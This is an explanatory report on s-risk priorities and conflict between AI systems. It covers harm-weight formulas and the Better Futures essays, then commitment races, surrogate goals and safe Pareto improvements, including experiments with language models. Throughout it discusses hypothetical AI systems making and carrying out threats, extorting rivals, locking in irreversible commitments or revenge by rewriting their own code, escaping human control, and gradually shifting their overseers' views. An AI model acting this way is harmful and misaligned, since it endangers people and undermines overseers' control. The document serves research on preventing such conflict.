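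Now suppose that threats take up 1 per cent of the stars. Someone who counts good and harm separately, and thinks there is also a limit to how bad things can get, reaches that limit as well and scores the future at 1 − 1 = 0. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, the harm outweighs the good by an astronomical factor. For someone who subtracts first, the result changes abruptly when *w* passes 99. At a *w* of 50, about half of the good is left, which is enough to make the future worth almost 1. The future is still worth almost 1 at 98. Just above 99, there is more harm than good, and the future is terrible.

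*No Easy Eutopia* uses a jump like this as an objection to subtracting harms from goods first. If millions of galaxies of misery exactly balanced millions of galaxies of happiness, the future would be no better than extinction on this view, but adding one pleasant solar system would make it mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it more natural to count goods and harms separately.

They also doubt that there is a limit to how bad things can get. It seems more plausible that any terrible future could be made twice as terrible. If there were a limit and the world were already close to it, someone who counted good and bad separately would accept any amount of additional torture for a small benefit. Someone who subtracted the bad from the good first would accept a gamble with even odds of either vastly more torture or enough good to cancel the harm done so far.

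The table gives Forethought's conclusions about whether groups with different values could reach a mostly great future by bargaining. A mostly great future is one more than half as good as the best that humanity could realistically achieve. The middle column assumes that executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources.

| Moral view | With some executed threats | If nobody carries out threats |
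|---|---|---|
| Limited goods, harms subtracted first, harms not much heavier | Likely | Likely |
| Limited goods, harms subtracted first, harms much heavier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Limited goods, harms counted separately | Unlikely, and at best worth about zero | Likely |
| Unlimited goods, harms not much heavier | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Unlimited goods, harms much heavier | Unlikely | Doubtful |

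People with linear views who weigh harms and goods equally gain the least from preventing threats. They need almost all resources to go to one very specific use, and other groups will want those resources for something else whether or not anyone makes threats. For most other views, whether a good compromise is possible depends on threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifice.

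For someone who counts harms separately, executed threats are no worse than anything else that causes the same misery. One miserable star system spoils the future just as much whether it results from a threat, a cruel ruler or careless treatment of digital minds. If there is also a limit to how bad things can get, accidental suffering might already have reached it, and preventing threats would achieve almost nothing by itself. This view gives a strong reason to eliminate suffering in general, but a weaker reason to focus on conflict.

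The risk of executed threats also complicates the question of how many powers there should be. A reader of the summary argued that concentrating power is risky because those who hold it might all lack good values. Moorhouse agreed, at least for people who think that the first goods matter most, but added that the expected quantity of harm might also grow with the number of actors. If ten powers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of carrying out a terrible threat, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would do so.

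### Why threateners use harm, and what extortion costs

Alice could also pressure Bob by threatening to destroy something he values or to stop doing something he likes. Forethought finds these threats less worrying because Alice can usually get more leverage for the same sacrifice by threatening to cause harm.

Suppose she is willing to spend one unit of resources on carrying out her threat, and Bob's *w* is 100. If she spends it on the worst harm, Bob would consider it as bad as losing 100 units of the best goods. If she only refuses to spend it on something he values, he loses at most one unit. To match the worst harm through destruction, she would have to destroy 100 units' worth of good things with one unit's worth of weapons while Bob tried to stop her. That could be possible, since a bomb costs far less than the city it destroys. If Bob's *w* is 1, destruction may well be the more powerful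 threat.

This example suggests that *w* and *t* are related, although the formula treats them as independent. The more Bob minds suffering, the more Alice can hope to gain by threatening to cause it. People with a high *w* may therefore face more threats, as well as lose more from each one, unless they can convince others that they will never give in. Forethought notes that some decision theories leave people more vulnerable to threats than others do, but doesn't pursue the point.

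Bob can also lose most of what he has even if no animal suffers. Suppose he controls 30 per cent of the world's resources, his *w* is 50, and Alice can credibly threaten to spend 1 per cent of the world's resources on the worst harms. He considers her doing so as bad as losing 50 per cent of the world's resources, so he would rather give up everything he owns. Forethought adds that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats, in which case they can lose resources to extortion but won't gain any from it.

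To include this loss, let *e* be the share of the world's resources that altruists surrender to extortion. The value of the future becomes (1 − *t* − *e*) − *wt*. For a classical utilitarian with a *w* of 1, executed threats that take up 1 per cent of resources reduce this value by 2 points out of 100, while surrendering 20 per cent of resources reduces it by 20. For someone with a *w* of 1,000, the same threats reduce it by about 1,000 points, and the surrendered resources still reduce it by 20.

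This affects which remedies people should want. A surrogate goal, like the one about simulated clouds, prevents the suffering but not the extortion. The person with a *w* of 1,000 would value that highly. The classical utilitarian would gain much more from a measure that stopped Alice from making threats than from a surrogate goal.

Laws might do that. Most legal systems already treat a threat of violence as a crime and let people escape contracts signed under duress. They do less about threats to withhold something good, so a law against threats of harm might lead Alice to make those instead, which would probably be an improvement. But existing laws don't prevent every value-destroying threat, and Forethought takes this as a sign that the line may be very hard to draw objectively. Bob would want to forbid any mistreatment of animals, for instance, while Alice might see that as a ban on ordinary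 farming. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that groups with very different values would agree on a reliable law against threats or keep to it.

### Criticism of how the essays treat negative futures

*Convergence and Compromise* warns that threats could make the future worse than extinction, but the headline figures of its series, *Better Futures*, leave that possibility out. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, which introduced the series in August 2025, MacAskill multiplies the chance that humanity survives by the value of the future if it does. He counts losing control to an AI that creates nothing of value as not surviving. With an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future that achieves 10 per cent of its potential, the expected loss from failing to survive is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the expected loss from failing to flourish is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times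 as large.

Neither number in this model can be negative, so survival can never count as bad. *No Easy Eutopia* has a similar limitation when it describes the value of the future as a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. In one example, six factors average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because one of them is 0.03. If that factor were −0.03, the product would be −0.021, and raising the other five would make the future worse. A civilisation that carried out terrible threats might be like this, because better technology and more resources would let it do more harm.

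One reader of the introductory post objected that survival is only good if the future is good. They doubted it would be, because most wild animals may have bad lives and people may create digital minds that suffer. MacAskill agreed with the main point and said it was partly why he worked on the subject. He thought wild animals would matter little, because the Sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, enough for digital beings to outnumber animals by more than a billion to one.

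He added an argument that strengthens the objection. Efforts to prevent a catastrophe are most likely to make the difference in a world where catastrophe was likely. Such a world is probably going badly in other ways, perhaps because its great powers are at war. The futures that alignment research saves may therefore be worse than average, and threats also seem likely in a world full of hostile rivals.

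The criticism came up again in April 2026, when the Effective Altruism Forum highlighted the essays for a week (Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader objected that the series assumes a good future by default. The reader thought that if people can redesign themselves and their descendants, and competition selects which beliefs spread, future people will be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average.

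Moorhouse conceded that the series doesn't discuss negative futures, but said this was "not because Will or I think they are worth ignoring". He and MacAskill didn't consider such futures very unlikely either, but left them out to focus their argument on improving good futures. MacAskill makes a similar admission in the summary of *Convergence and Compromise*. He writes that partial agreement and trade raise the expected value of the future comfortably above 1 per cent of its potential, at least if one sets s-risks aside, which he calls "a big caveat!"

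By the formula, if the future would otherwise achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its potential, worst-case threats that took up an average of 5 to 9 per cent of resources would cancel all of that value at a *w* of 1. At a *w* of 100, an average of 0.05 to 0.1 per cent would be enough. The omission is therefore tolerable for someone who weighs goods and harms equally and expects few threats, but a suffering-focused person can't take much reassurance from MacAskill's estimate.

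On moral views that set no limit on how bad a future can be, even a small chance of disaster can decide whether survival is desirable. *No Easy Eutopia* illustrates such a view with a best feasible future worth 1 and a worst feasible future worth −10,000. A 1 in 10,001 chance of the worst future would then cancel out a 10,000 in 10,001 chance of the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that such views may favour extinction, and consider this a reason to doubt the views.

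### Alignment and threat prevention compared

This example uses invented numbers. A future in which humans keep control and nobody carries out threats is worth 100 points, and one in which humans lose control is worth zero. There is a 20 per cent chance that humans lose control, and a 10 per cent chance that executed threats take up 1 per cent of resources. Is it better to cut the chance of losing control from 20 to 19 per cent, or the chance of executed threats from 10 to 9 per cent?

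Suppose first that threats occur only where humans keep control, in 10 per cent of those futures. An executed threat lowers a future's value by 1 + *w* points, with 1 for the goods that nobody produces and *w* for the harm. A future under human control is therefore worth 100 − 0.1(1 + *w*) points on average, and cutting the chance of losing control by one percentage point gains a hundredth of that. Cutting the chance of threats by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 0.8 × (1 + *w*) points, because it helps only in the 80 per cent of cases where humans keep control.

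Suppose instead that threats are equally likely after humans lose control. The harm is then the same whether or not humans keep control.

| Harm weight (*w*) | Gain from alignment, threats only under human control | Gain from threat prevention, threats only under human control | Gain from alignment, threats equally likely either way | Gain from threat prevention, threats equally likely either way |
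|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.016 | 0.999 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.088 | 0.999 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.899 | 0.808 | 0.999 | 1.008 |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 8.008 | 0.999 | 10.008 |

At a *w* of 1, alignment comes out ahead by about 62 to 1 if threats occur only under human control, and by about 55 to 1 if they are equally likely with or without human control. Someone who weighs goods and harms equally can therefore put alignment first without deciding between these two assumptions.

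At a *w* of 100, threat prevention and alignment are nearly tied. Threat prevention overtakes alignment at a *w* of about 99 if threats are equally likely with or without human control, and at about 110 if they occur only under human control. At a *w* of 1,000, alignment is worth about nothing if threats occur only under human control, because the futures it saves contain as much harm as good on average. If threats are equally likely either way, alignment's value is unchanged, and threat prevention is worth ten times more.

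There is some reason to assume that threats need human control. If a single AI controlled everything and was indifferent to suffering, nobody would have a reason to threaten it with suffering. But if humans lost control, several systems might share power, and one of them might have picked up enough human values to be worth extorting. The truth probably lies between these two cases, though closer to the first if one indifferent system takes over completely.

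Several of the inputs could shift these results a great deal.

If threats took up 0.1 per cent of resources instead of 1 per cent, the near-tie would occur at a *w* of about 1,000 instead of about 100. Because the formula is linear, only the average share matters, so a 10 per cent chance that threats take up 1 per cent of resources is as bad as a 1 per cent chance that they take up 10 per cent.

If people kept control but achieved only a tenth of what was possible, alignment would save much less, and threats that used 1 per cent of resources would outweigh it at a *w* of about 11. This again assumes that the threateners do as much harm as they can.

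**How hard each risk is to reduce.** A one-point cut removes a twentieth of a 20 per cent risk but a tenth of a 10 per cent risk. If the same effort removed an equal fraction of either risk, alignment would do twice as well in the comparison, and the two would tie at a *w* of 199 under either assumption about where threats occur. Nobody knows whether a year of research on threats removes as large a fraction of its risk as a year of alignment research does.

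If altruists also surrendered 20 per cent of the world's resources to extortion in the futures with executed threats, and threats occurred only under human control, alignment's lead at a *w* of 1 would shrink from 62:1 to less than 6:1. For classical utilitarians, extortion is probably the most important omission.

**Suffering after a takeover.** In the illustration, a future without human control has a value of zero, but a misaligned AI might create suffering minds because they were useful. If it used 0.1 per cent of resources in ways as bad as the worst threats, that future would score −100 at a *w* of 1,000. Cutting the chance of losing control would again gain about one point, even if threats occurred only under human control.

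The illustration also treats the two risks as separate, but successful alignment might change how often AI systems make or carry out threats. If only systems outside human control did so, alignment would prevent threats as well as save good futures. With the same inputs, alignment would then remain the higher priority until *w* reached 1,000.

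## Whether aligned or highly capable AI systems would avoid conflict anyway

In a 2022 series of posts with Martin and DiGiovanni, Clifton argues that research on AI conflict makes a difference only under two conditions. First, AI systems must sometimes get into damaging conflicts if nobody works on the problem. Second, intent alignment must be either insufficient for preventing those conflicts or unnecessary for reducing them, because otherwise alignment research would already cover everything useful.

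Suppose two AI systems come close to war over a region of space. They might inspect each other, agree on who would probably win, and divide the region accordingly, in which case years of research on AI conflict would have achieved nothing. Or both might be trying to serve their overseers but fight because of a rushed commitment that neither overseer would have approved, so alignment would not have been enough to prevent war. Or both might have escaped human control but reach a settlement because their developers had avoided training them to enjoy a rival's losses, in which case people would have reduced conflict without alignment.

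### Why rational agents fight

Two sides that go to war could usually both have done better by agreeing to the likely result without fighting. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained why rational leaders might fight anyway, and Clifton extends his account to AI systems. In the examples below, systems A and B dispute a resource worth 100 units, and a war would do 10 units of damage to each.

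**Private information.** Suppose A doesn't know how strong B is. There is an 80 per cent chance that B is weak and would win a war a tenth of the time, and a 20 per cent chance that B is strong and would win half the time. Fighting is then worth 10 − 10 = 0 to a weak B and 50 − 10 = 40 to a strong one. If A offers 40 units, B accepts either way and A keeps 60. If A offers 1 unit, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, so A gets 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 40, or about 87, on average. A therefore does better on average with the low offer, despite the 20 per cent risk of war. A strong B can't prevent the war by saying it is strong, because a weak B would say the same.

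**Inability to commit.** Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, but B is growing stronger, and by next year A's chance will be 20 per cent. Fighting now is worth 50 units to A. Next year B could get 70 by fighting, so it would never leave A more than 30. B would promise A 55 units to avoid a war today, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger, so A attacks. Drawing lots for something indivisible, such as a holy site, can fail in the same way, because the loser may decide to fight after all.

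Two systems may miscoordinate by each committing to a demand before learning the other's demand. If the demands are incompatible, neither can back down.

**A taste for conflict.** If each side would win a war half the time, both prefer peace as long as they get more than 40 units, so they can settle within a range of 20 units. If each also counts a unit lost by its rival as worth half a unit gained by itself, each needs about 47 units to settle, and the range shrinks to about 7. A liking for risk also makes war more attractive. At the extreme, an unforgiving system might rather punish its rival forever than accept any settlement except the one it prefers.

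### How two systems could both demand 60 per cent

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example of miscoordination in its April 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done, so the demands add up to 120 per cent and neither successor can change its demand.

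Two systems can end up in conflict even if both reason well. Suppose that they split a resource equally, 50 units each, if neither commits, that a system that commits alone gets 60 and leaves the other 40, and that both get 10 if they fight. A system that commits gains 10 units if its rival hasn't committed and loses 30 if the rival has. Committing is therefore better on average if the chance that the rival has committed is below 25 per cent. If each system puts that chance at 20 per cent, both commit and get 10 units each.

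One remedy is for a system to commit to 60 per cent unless the other side has made an incompatible commitment, but a rival that knew about this exception could exploit it by demanding 90 per cent and waiting for the first system to back down. Fear of this might lead both systems to make their demands unconditional.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the general problem for agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, not about who behaved badly in the past. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to threats it believes. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. All the agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit while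 it still knows very little.

Even a commitment to resist bullying can lead to war. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit early on to punishing bullies but have different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

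Suppose A and B can each get at most 100 units. A can get up to 50 without reducing what B can get, but each unit beyond that reduces it by two. The Nash standard gives A 50 and B 100, while the other standard gives each about 67. If B follows the Nash standard and A follows the other, each regards what the other thinks is a fair demand as bullying. When they meet years later, both carry out the punishment they committed to.

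### The case for expecting peace

Very capable AI systems might be able to overcome secrecy and distrust. A system could let a rival inspect a copy of it until the rival understood its strength and its commitments. If a system wanted to hide a weakness, both sides could have copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what was needed to make a deal. To guarantee a treaty, they could build a joint successor whose goal was to carry it out, which Clifton calls a "value handshake".

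If AI systems can prove how strong they are, that is sometimes enough to end secrecy about it. The strongest systems would offer proof to get better terms. Rivals would then assume that a silent system was weaker, so the strongest of the remaining systems would also want to offer proof, and so on. This works only if a system can prove its strength without exposing a weakness that a rival could attack.

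Yudkowsky gives another reason for optimism in a statement that appears in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025). He argues that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock. Nobody would bother to threaten a rock, because it can't give in. A rational agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade, but "it doesn't benefit from building into itself a capacity to respond to threats".

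Whether an agent gives in to threats depends on how it makes decisions. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause, so once Alice has made a believable threat, Bob may do better by giving in. Yudkowsky prefers theories that take into account how others predict an agent's decisions. If Alice can foresee that Bob will refuse, she has no reason to threaten him. A high enough chance of refusal can also deter her. If she would gain 30 units from his surrender and lose 5 by carrying out a failed threat, threatening him is worthwhile only when he gives in more than one time in seven.

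A similar policy could deal with greedy demands. If a system considers an equal split fair, and a refusal would leave both sides with nothing, it could accept a demand for 60 per cent with slightly less than 5/6 probability and a demand for 90 per cent with slightly less than 5/9 probability. In both cases, the other side would get slightly less than 50 per cent on average. Demanding more than half would therefore get the other side less on average than an equal split, however early it had committed to the demand.

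Some people who work on AI conflict share part of this optimism. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. But DiGiovanni thinks the usual arguments for peace are too weak and are made too confidently.

### Why those arguments may fail

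AI systems may become able to start a destructive war before they can design a trustworthy successor or understand a rival's inner workings. They might then be little better than human governments at proving their intentions. Building a more transparent successor could also take long enough for a less scrupulous rival to get ahead. Clifton points out that some limits might be permanent. For example, the only way to learn how willing a distant civilisation is to fight might be to run computationally demanding simulations of what it would do in many situations.

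This verification doesn't help if both sides locked in their demands beforehand. More credible commitments could make matters worse by encouraging systems to commit to threats more often.

Refusing threats has a similar weakness, because it deters only people who adjust their behaviour to it. Yudkowsky makes an exception for opponents that accept losses to punish particular ways of making decisions, but more ordinary opponents can also ignore a refusal. Alice might commit to her threat before learning Bob's policy because she expects most people like him to give in. She can then ignore his refusal for the same reason he ignores her threat, which is to avoid losing bargaining power.

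How much this matters depends on what Alice threatens to do. In the example at the start of the report, Bob lost 30 units if he gave in and 50 if Alice carried out her threat. Suppose Alice will certainly threaten Bob if she knows he gives in, and will threaten him with probability *r* if she knows he refuses. Refusing is better for him if 50*r* is less than 30, so *r* must be below 60 per cent. If the threatened harm is as bad to him as losing 1,000 units, *r* must be below 3 per cent. A high harm weight therefore makes refusal a much riskier policy.

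The policy of sometimes rejecting greedy demands requires the two sides to agree on what is greedy. DiGiovanni doubts that all AI systems will converge on the same standard. Even two systems with the same decision theory might model a dispute differently, notice different evidence, or have learned from dealings with different rivals. They may also have to make important bargaining decisions long before they are as wise as they will eventually become.

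Yudkowsky has proposed a way to handle honest disagreements about fairness. Each side starts with the deal it considers fair, then offers a series of fallbacks, each of which lowers its own payoff by 2 units and its opponent's by 1. Unless their standards are very different, the two series meet at a deal that wastes some value but is much better than war. Neither side can gain by starting from a more selfish standard.

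DiGiovanni objects that one side might refuse to take part. If an aligned system proposes the procedure to a misaligned one, the misaligned system may suspect that the aligned system will demand more once it knows that failed negotiations won't lead to war. If the misaligned system also expects the aligned one to back down without the procedure, it will decline. The aligned system could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove how it would have negotiated without the procedure.

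Another proposed solution is for agents to be "updateless", meaning they follow the policy they would have chosen before learning information that weakens their position. An updateless agent wouldn't need to rush into crude commitments, since it could work out later what a wiser version of itself would have committed to. But if two such agents each disregard what the other has demanded, they are still choosing as if neither knew the other's demand, and both may demand 60 per cent of what they are dividing.

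Human experience is only mildly reassuring. Most people would pay a ransom for a relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Powerful AI systems might have no government above them, at least at first. Kokotajlo adds that an AI could make a lifelong vow of revenge by changing its code, whereas people usually can't keep such a vow even if they want to. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than any human, or may not care about their reputation because they don't expect to meet many equals.

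These objections show that intelligence doesn't guarantee peace, but they give little indication of how often intelligent systems would fail to avoid conflict. Kokotajlo doesn't consider disastrous commitments the default outcome. The danger seems greatest early on, when several systems are powerful enough to fight and none has had much time to think about bargaining.

### Whether alignment would be enough

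Alignment would remove some causes of conflict. If an AI system becomes spiteful when its developers didn't want it to, it is misaligned, and finding and removing the spite is alignment research. A system that tries to do what its overseers want should also consult them before doing anything irreversible.

Consultation could fail in several ways. The system may have locked in a way of bargaining before anyone saw that it mattered. Its advice during a long dispute may gradually change its overseers' views until they approve of things they would once have rejected. Or a catastrophe may have killed the overseers, leaving an obedient system to act on its best guess about what they wanted.

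An AI system that means well could still guess wrong about what people want. Human negotiators often assume that whatever helps the other side must hurt their own, so they miss deals that would help both. An AI that learned from their behaviour might wrongly conclude that they wanted their opponents to do badly. The AI's mistake could go unnoticed in ordinary business but matter a great deal in a war.

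*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AI systems serving different people will have conflicting aims because the people do, and that these systems may act too quickly for courts, elections or diplomacy to settle the disputes. It also argues that only a process the affected people endorse can resolve such conflicts. If the people overseeing these systems want to fight, however, technical changes to the systems are unlikely to help much, and the problem becomes political.

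People who put alignment first can reply that aligned AI assistants will be able to study bargaining much faster than humans can today. This is a good reason to leave many theoretical questions for later, but a weaker reason to postpone work on how to use the assistants well, or on decisions that developers might lock in before the assistants are available. The Center on Long-Term Risk is preparing to delegate some of its research to AI, but in April 2026 it found the models available then mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

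### Whether anyone could influence misaligned systems

If alignment fails, detailed instructions about bargaining will probably fail too, because the system won't be trying to follow them. Developers might still influence broader tendencies that the system acquires early in training, before it knows enough about training to behave well just to get through it.

Suppose developers train two AI security guards in the same environment and keep whichever scores higher. A guard can improve its chances by sabotaging the other, so the training may reward a preference for harming rivals. The developers could remove that incentive by scoring each guard on its own performance. They could do this without knowing what other goals the guards were learning or whether the guards would turn out to be aligned.

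Human evolution offers a rough parallel. Someone observing it would have had trouble predicting exactly what people would come to value, but could have foreseen from the way people competed and cooperated that they would sometimes want to help or harm each other.

Research on model personas tests a related idea in today's language models. But nobody has shown that a peaceful tendency would survive in a system that later developed goals its makers didn't intend. The assumption that it would survive is the weakest step in the argument that conflict can be reduced without alignment, and people focused on reducing suffering have the most reason to find out whether it's true.

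### How safe Pareto improvements work

A safe Pareto improvement makes failed bargaining less harmful while leaving each side's bargaining position as it was. The parties don't have to agree on what would be fair or predict who would have won. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain the surrogate goal with a business dispute. Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his company. Bob can protect himself as follows:

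1. Before any dispute, he gives his AI agent an additional goal of preventing Alice from burning her own money. The agent treats a threat to burn $100 exactly as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on the advertisements.
2. Alice checks that the agent really has this goal. If she doubts it, she will threaten to run the advertisements instead.
3. She can now make either threat at the same cost and with the same chance of success. To give her a reason to choose the harmless one, Bob can make his agent slightly more likely to give in to it.
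4. If the agent gives in, Bob leaves the market, as he might have done anyway. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she burns $100 and his company is unharmed.

Alice loses nothing by this arrangement, but she would lose if Bob committed never to give in. She therefore has less reason to resist the arrangement.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a policy in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning a model to respond the same way to both threats worked much better, as did a procedure with three separate prompts. In that procedure, the model decides whether the threat is a surrogate one, rewrites it if so as the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. If it could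 see the original, it might refuse because it knew the threat was harmless.

The three-prompt procedure also had the fewest side effects, such as the model trying to stop people from burning money when nobody had made a threat. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which was old by 2026. More importantly, the tests show that a model can behave in the required way, but they don't show that a threatener would believe it will.

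Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. Both drivers would like to avoid a crash, but if each expects to dare while the other swerves, no single deal will satisfy both. They can instead agree to change the payoffs of every outcome:

| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
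|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice as before and should play the same way. If both make the same choice, both do better than in the original game. Otherwise, the player who swerves does better and the other does equally well. The players write their choices on paper and bind themselves in advance to act on the result.

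The extra value comes from an option that player 2 would never normally take, which is to concede and get nothing while player 1 gets 8. If the papers show that player 1 dares and player 2 swerves, player 2 concedes and player 1 hands over 3 units, leaving player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3. If "dare" is written on both papers, the players hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash, and otherwise both swerve. They keep some risk of a crash because removing it would make daring safer and give both players a reason to dare more often.

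In simulated conflict and other forms of renegotiation, AI systems keep their demands but agree on a less destructive way to settle the dispute if bargaining fails. Suppose A demands half of the influence over a future superintelligence's values, while B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. They could keep those demands but agree that if bargaining fails, both will try to take over without using doomsday devices. They would still fight, but less destructively. In a simulated war, they would accept the result of a simulation instead of fighting.

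*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies AI systems that can read each other's programs and renegotiate in this way. Under certain assumptions about what the systems believe, each prefers to renegotiate and does at least as well as if it had conceded fully to the other's demand. If both demand 60 per cent, each then gets at least 40 units, compared with 10 in the war described earlier.

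### What if AI systems would use them by default?

If these arrangements help everyone, capable AI systems should adopt them without being told to. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that they "will likely be used by default". It doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, and its work addresses the remaining chance that early AI systems or their developers rule out the arrangements by mistake.

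Suppose developers adopt a sensible safety rule that forbids their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then kills everyone who could give approval, the AI can no longer adopt a surrogate goal, even if doing so would prevent something much worse. The developers could have avoided this by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached.

AI systems might also be able to use a safe Pareto improvement but decide against it. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes three obstacles in its list of research. A system that expects bargaining failures to be mild may demand more, much as a driver with good insurance may take more risks. Agreeing to take part may reveal information that leads others to bargain more aggressively. And the parties may disagree about which improvement to adopt, which recreates the original dispute.

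To overcome the first obstacle, a system could demand the same share whether or not its opponent takes part in a safe Pareto improvement. But this may not be enough, because the prospect of one could still lead the system to demand more, making conflict more likely with opponents that don't take part. For example, a system that expects most opponents to take part might demand 60 per cent from everyone, even though it would demand only 50 per cent from an opponent it knew wouldn't take part.

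For this reason, it may be important to adopt a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand. An agent that already cares about the surrogate has something to lose if bargaining fails, so it has no reason to become reckless. If someone else sets the demands first and adds the surrogate goal afterwards, they can demand more at little risk to themselves. A surrogate goal could therefore be adopted too late to help, even if nobody had ruled it out.

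Besides testing current models, the Center plans to suggest cheap precautions to AI companies. The Center's concession limits how much this modest programme can achieve. Suppose that incompatible demands would lead to terrible threats being carried out in 10 per cent of futures if nobody used safe Pareto improvements, and that AI systems will use effective ones 90 per cent of the time anyway. The remaining risk is then 1 per cent, and work that removed a tenth of it would cut the overall risk by 0.1 percentage points.

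In the earlier comparison, threat prevention and alignment were about equally valuable at a harm weight of 100 when each cut its risk by one percentage point. If threat prevention cut its risk by only 0.1 points, and threats were equally likely with or without human control, the two would be equally valuable at a harm weight of about 1,000. The concession matters less for work on spite, because a system that enjoys its rival's losses may not want a less harmful conflict.

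### Which moral views still have a reason to prevent conflict

For people who mainly fear losing a good future, nearly all the value of conflict research comes from futures where alignment succeeds. They have reason to worry about aligned systems that make rushed commitments, misunderstand their overseers or outlive them. If they became convinced that aligned systems would avoid conflict, they could leave this research to others.

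Preventing conflict after alignment has failed is worthwhile mainly for people who give substantial weight to outcomes worse than extinction. If two misaligned systems used 1 per cent of all resources on the worst threats, someone with a harm weight of 1 would count the harm as only 1 point on the 100-point scale used earlier. A classical utilitarian can therefore agree that such a conflict is bad and still prefer to put nearly all effort into preventing loss of control.

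The two groups should therefore favour different projects. Guidance for the overseers of aligned systems helps only if alignment succeeds, while training that avoids rewarding spite might help either way. Safe Pareto improvements could also help in both cases. A misaligned AI has no obvious reason to sabotage them, because it would benefit too.

Kokotajlo suggests that solving bargaining could be even more important than giving AI the right values. If an AI that shared human values got into fights with systems that didn't, people might wish they had built a paperclip maximiser instead. Someone with a harm weight of 1 would agree only if they expected extraordinarily destructive fights, because even a future that lost 90 per cent of its value would be better than one full of paperclips. At a harm weight of 1,000, executed threats that used 0.1 per cent of resources would make the paperclips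 preferable.

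## What moral uncertainty and uncertain side effects do to the ranking

Few people are certain which of these moral views is right. Someone might think there is a 60 per cent chance that goods and harms weigh equally and a 40 per cent chance that suffering matters far more, and still have to decide where to donate.

One method treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. The donor scores each option on each moral theory, multiplies each score by the probability that the theory is right, and picks the option with the highest total. This requires a common scale for all the theories, which the theories themselves don't include.

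### How the choice of scale changes the answer

Suppose a donor thinks two moral views are equally likely to be right. On the unbounded view, twice as much happiness is always twice as good, and suffering counts as much as happiness. On the bounded view, there is a limit to how good the future can get but no limit to how bad it can get.

The donor can fund alignment work that makes a good future 1 percentage point more likely, or other work that makes it 1 percentage point less likely that threats are carried out. On the unbounded view, a good future is worth 100 units of value, and carrying out the threats would reduce value by 2 units, one for the harm and one for the lost goods. On the bounded view, carrying out the threats would do ten times as much harm as a good future does good.

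The donor could assume that a good future is worth 100 points on both views, so the threats do 1,000 points of harm on the bounded view. Or they could assume that the suffering is equally bad on both views. The threats then do 1 point of harm on the bounded view, and a good future is worth 0.1 points.

| | Gain from alignment | Gain from preventing threats |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded view | 1 | 0.02 |
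| Bounded view, with good futures worth the same on both views | 1 | 10 |
| Average, with good futures worth the same on both views | 1 | 5.01 |
| Bounded view, with suffering equally bad on both views | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Average, with suffering equally bad on both views | 0.5 | 0.015 |

Preventing threats ranks above alignment by 5 to 1 if good futures are worth the same on both views, but alignment ranks higher by about 33 to 1 if suffering is equally bad on both. The donor's moral beliefs and forecasts are the same in both cases.

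In *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse object to any scale that fixes the value of the best possible future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unbounded view, this made the best possible future vastly better. If that future's score had to stay at 100, saving one life would score less than a billionth as much as before, and the unbounded view would hardly affect ordinary decisions. It seems absurd that a discovery about galaxies could have this effect.

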